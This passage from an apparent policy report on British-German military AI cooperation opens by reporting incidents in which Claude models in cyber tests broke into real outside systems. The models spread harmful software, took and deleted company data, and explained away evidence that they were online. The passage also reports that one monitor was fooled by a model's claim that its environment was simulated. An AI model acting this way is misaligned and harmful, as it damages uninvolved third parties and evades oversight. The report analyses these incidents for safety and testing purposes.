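The AI may also attack the wrong network. In September 2026 the American company Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cyber security tests. The safeguards were off in these incidents too. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they had not been told which systems belonged to the exercise.

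The outcomes differed considerably:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
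- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

At first Anthropic saw the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and by pursuing their task even though it could do harm. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

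Anthropic also gives reasons to think the problem is manageable. The models kept to their assigned task and did not try to hide what they did. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and the company's new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. However, another of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. The evaluation group METR is investigating independently.

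A military cyber command would switch off the usual safeguards for some of its work, and so lose one of these layers of protection. If its software entered the network of a hospital or a neutral country by mistake, the command could not easily excuse the intrusion by saying that the model had mistaken the operation for an exercise. The command would need to physically isolate its test networks and use something other than the model to restrict the software to a written list of permitted systems.

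### The case for using AI anyway

People make many of these mistakes without AI. In the practice rounds before the West Point experiment, the cadets identified only 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, even with a guide and unlimited time. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If an analyst at the end of a night shift is right about 90 per cent of the 1,000 vehicles, the analyst will flag 18 military and 98 civilian ones, twice as many false alarms as the software.

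People can also die when operators reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that people must always be able to overrule the software would not have saved the passengers.

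AI also lets a small staff do much more. According to the same study, an American corps used the Maven Smart System, which NATO has also bought, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An army without such software could lose its guns before it had located the enemy's. However, this comparison covers speed and staff numbers and gives little indication of how many of the targets were correct.

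Avoiding military AI would not protect the two countries from other people's AI. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best ones by six to ten months on the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, and the gap later narrowed. The institute warns that downloadable models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability. Even so, an enemy could probably use AI to attack the shared cloud without having a leading AI company of its own.

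These are good arguments for using AI to watch networks and sort drone footage, where people can check the results and often nobody would otherwise look. They are much weaker arguments for letting AI recommend how to respond to a nuclear threat, because there are too few real cases to test its advice on.

### What joint testing could reduce, and what shared software could spread

Joint testing could help most with false alarms. Britain and Germany could cheaply film thousands of civilian vehicles in ordinary traffic in both countries and in the Baltic states. They could then report what share of alarms are correct when 500, 20 and 2 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, instead of giving a single accuracy figure. If the AI mistook a tractor common in Lithuania but rare in Britain for a military vehicle, the test would reveal the error before a war.

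The two armies could also test soldiers and software together. British and German crews would use the software to work through the same footage, and testers would plant a few wrong answers and count how many each crew accepted. If one army's crews did clearly better, the other could copy their training. Tired crews should take part too, since a morning test is a poor guide to how crews perform in the middle of the night.

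Britain has an experienced institute for cyber tests, and Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own, as *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes. Together they could build test networks with active defenders, which Britain's test networks have lacked. But a joint network needs one named person to confirm that it has no connection to the internet, because otherwise each side may assume that the other has checked.

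Shared software also spreads mistakes. If both armies use the same recognition model and it mistakes a harvester for a tank, both will get the same false report. A German officer may then take the British report as confirmation of the German one, although both come from the same program. In the vehicle example, the officer would believe that 88 per cent of the doubly confirmed alarms were right, when the true figure was still 28 per cent. A faulty update could affect both forces on the same day, and an intruder in the shared cloud could reach both countries' data.

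The West Point cadets relied more on a system when they read that it had passed extensive testing, which is sensible if the testing was good. But if a joint test missed a fault, its report would lead well-trained officers in both countries to trust the faulty software more.

The simplest precaution is to label every report with the program and version that produced it, so nobody counts the same mistake twice. Each army should also be able to disconnect from the shared cloud and return to the previous version without the other's help. A separately trained second model would give more protection but would use up much of the money the two countries hope to save by working together.
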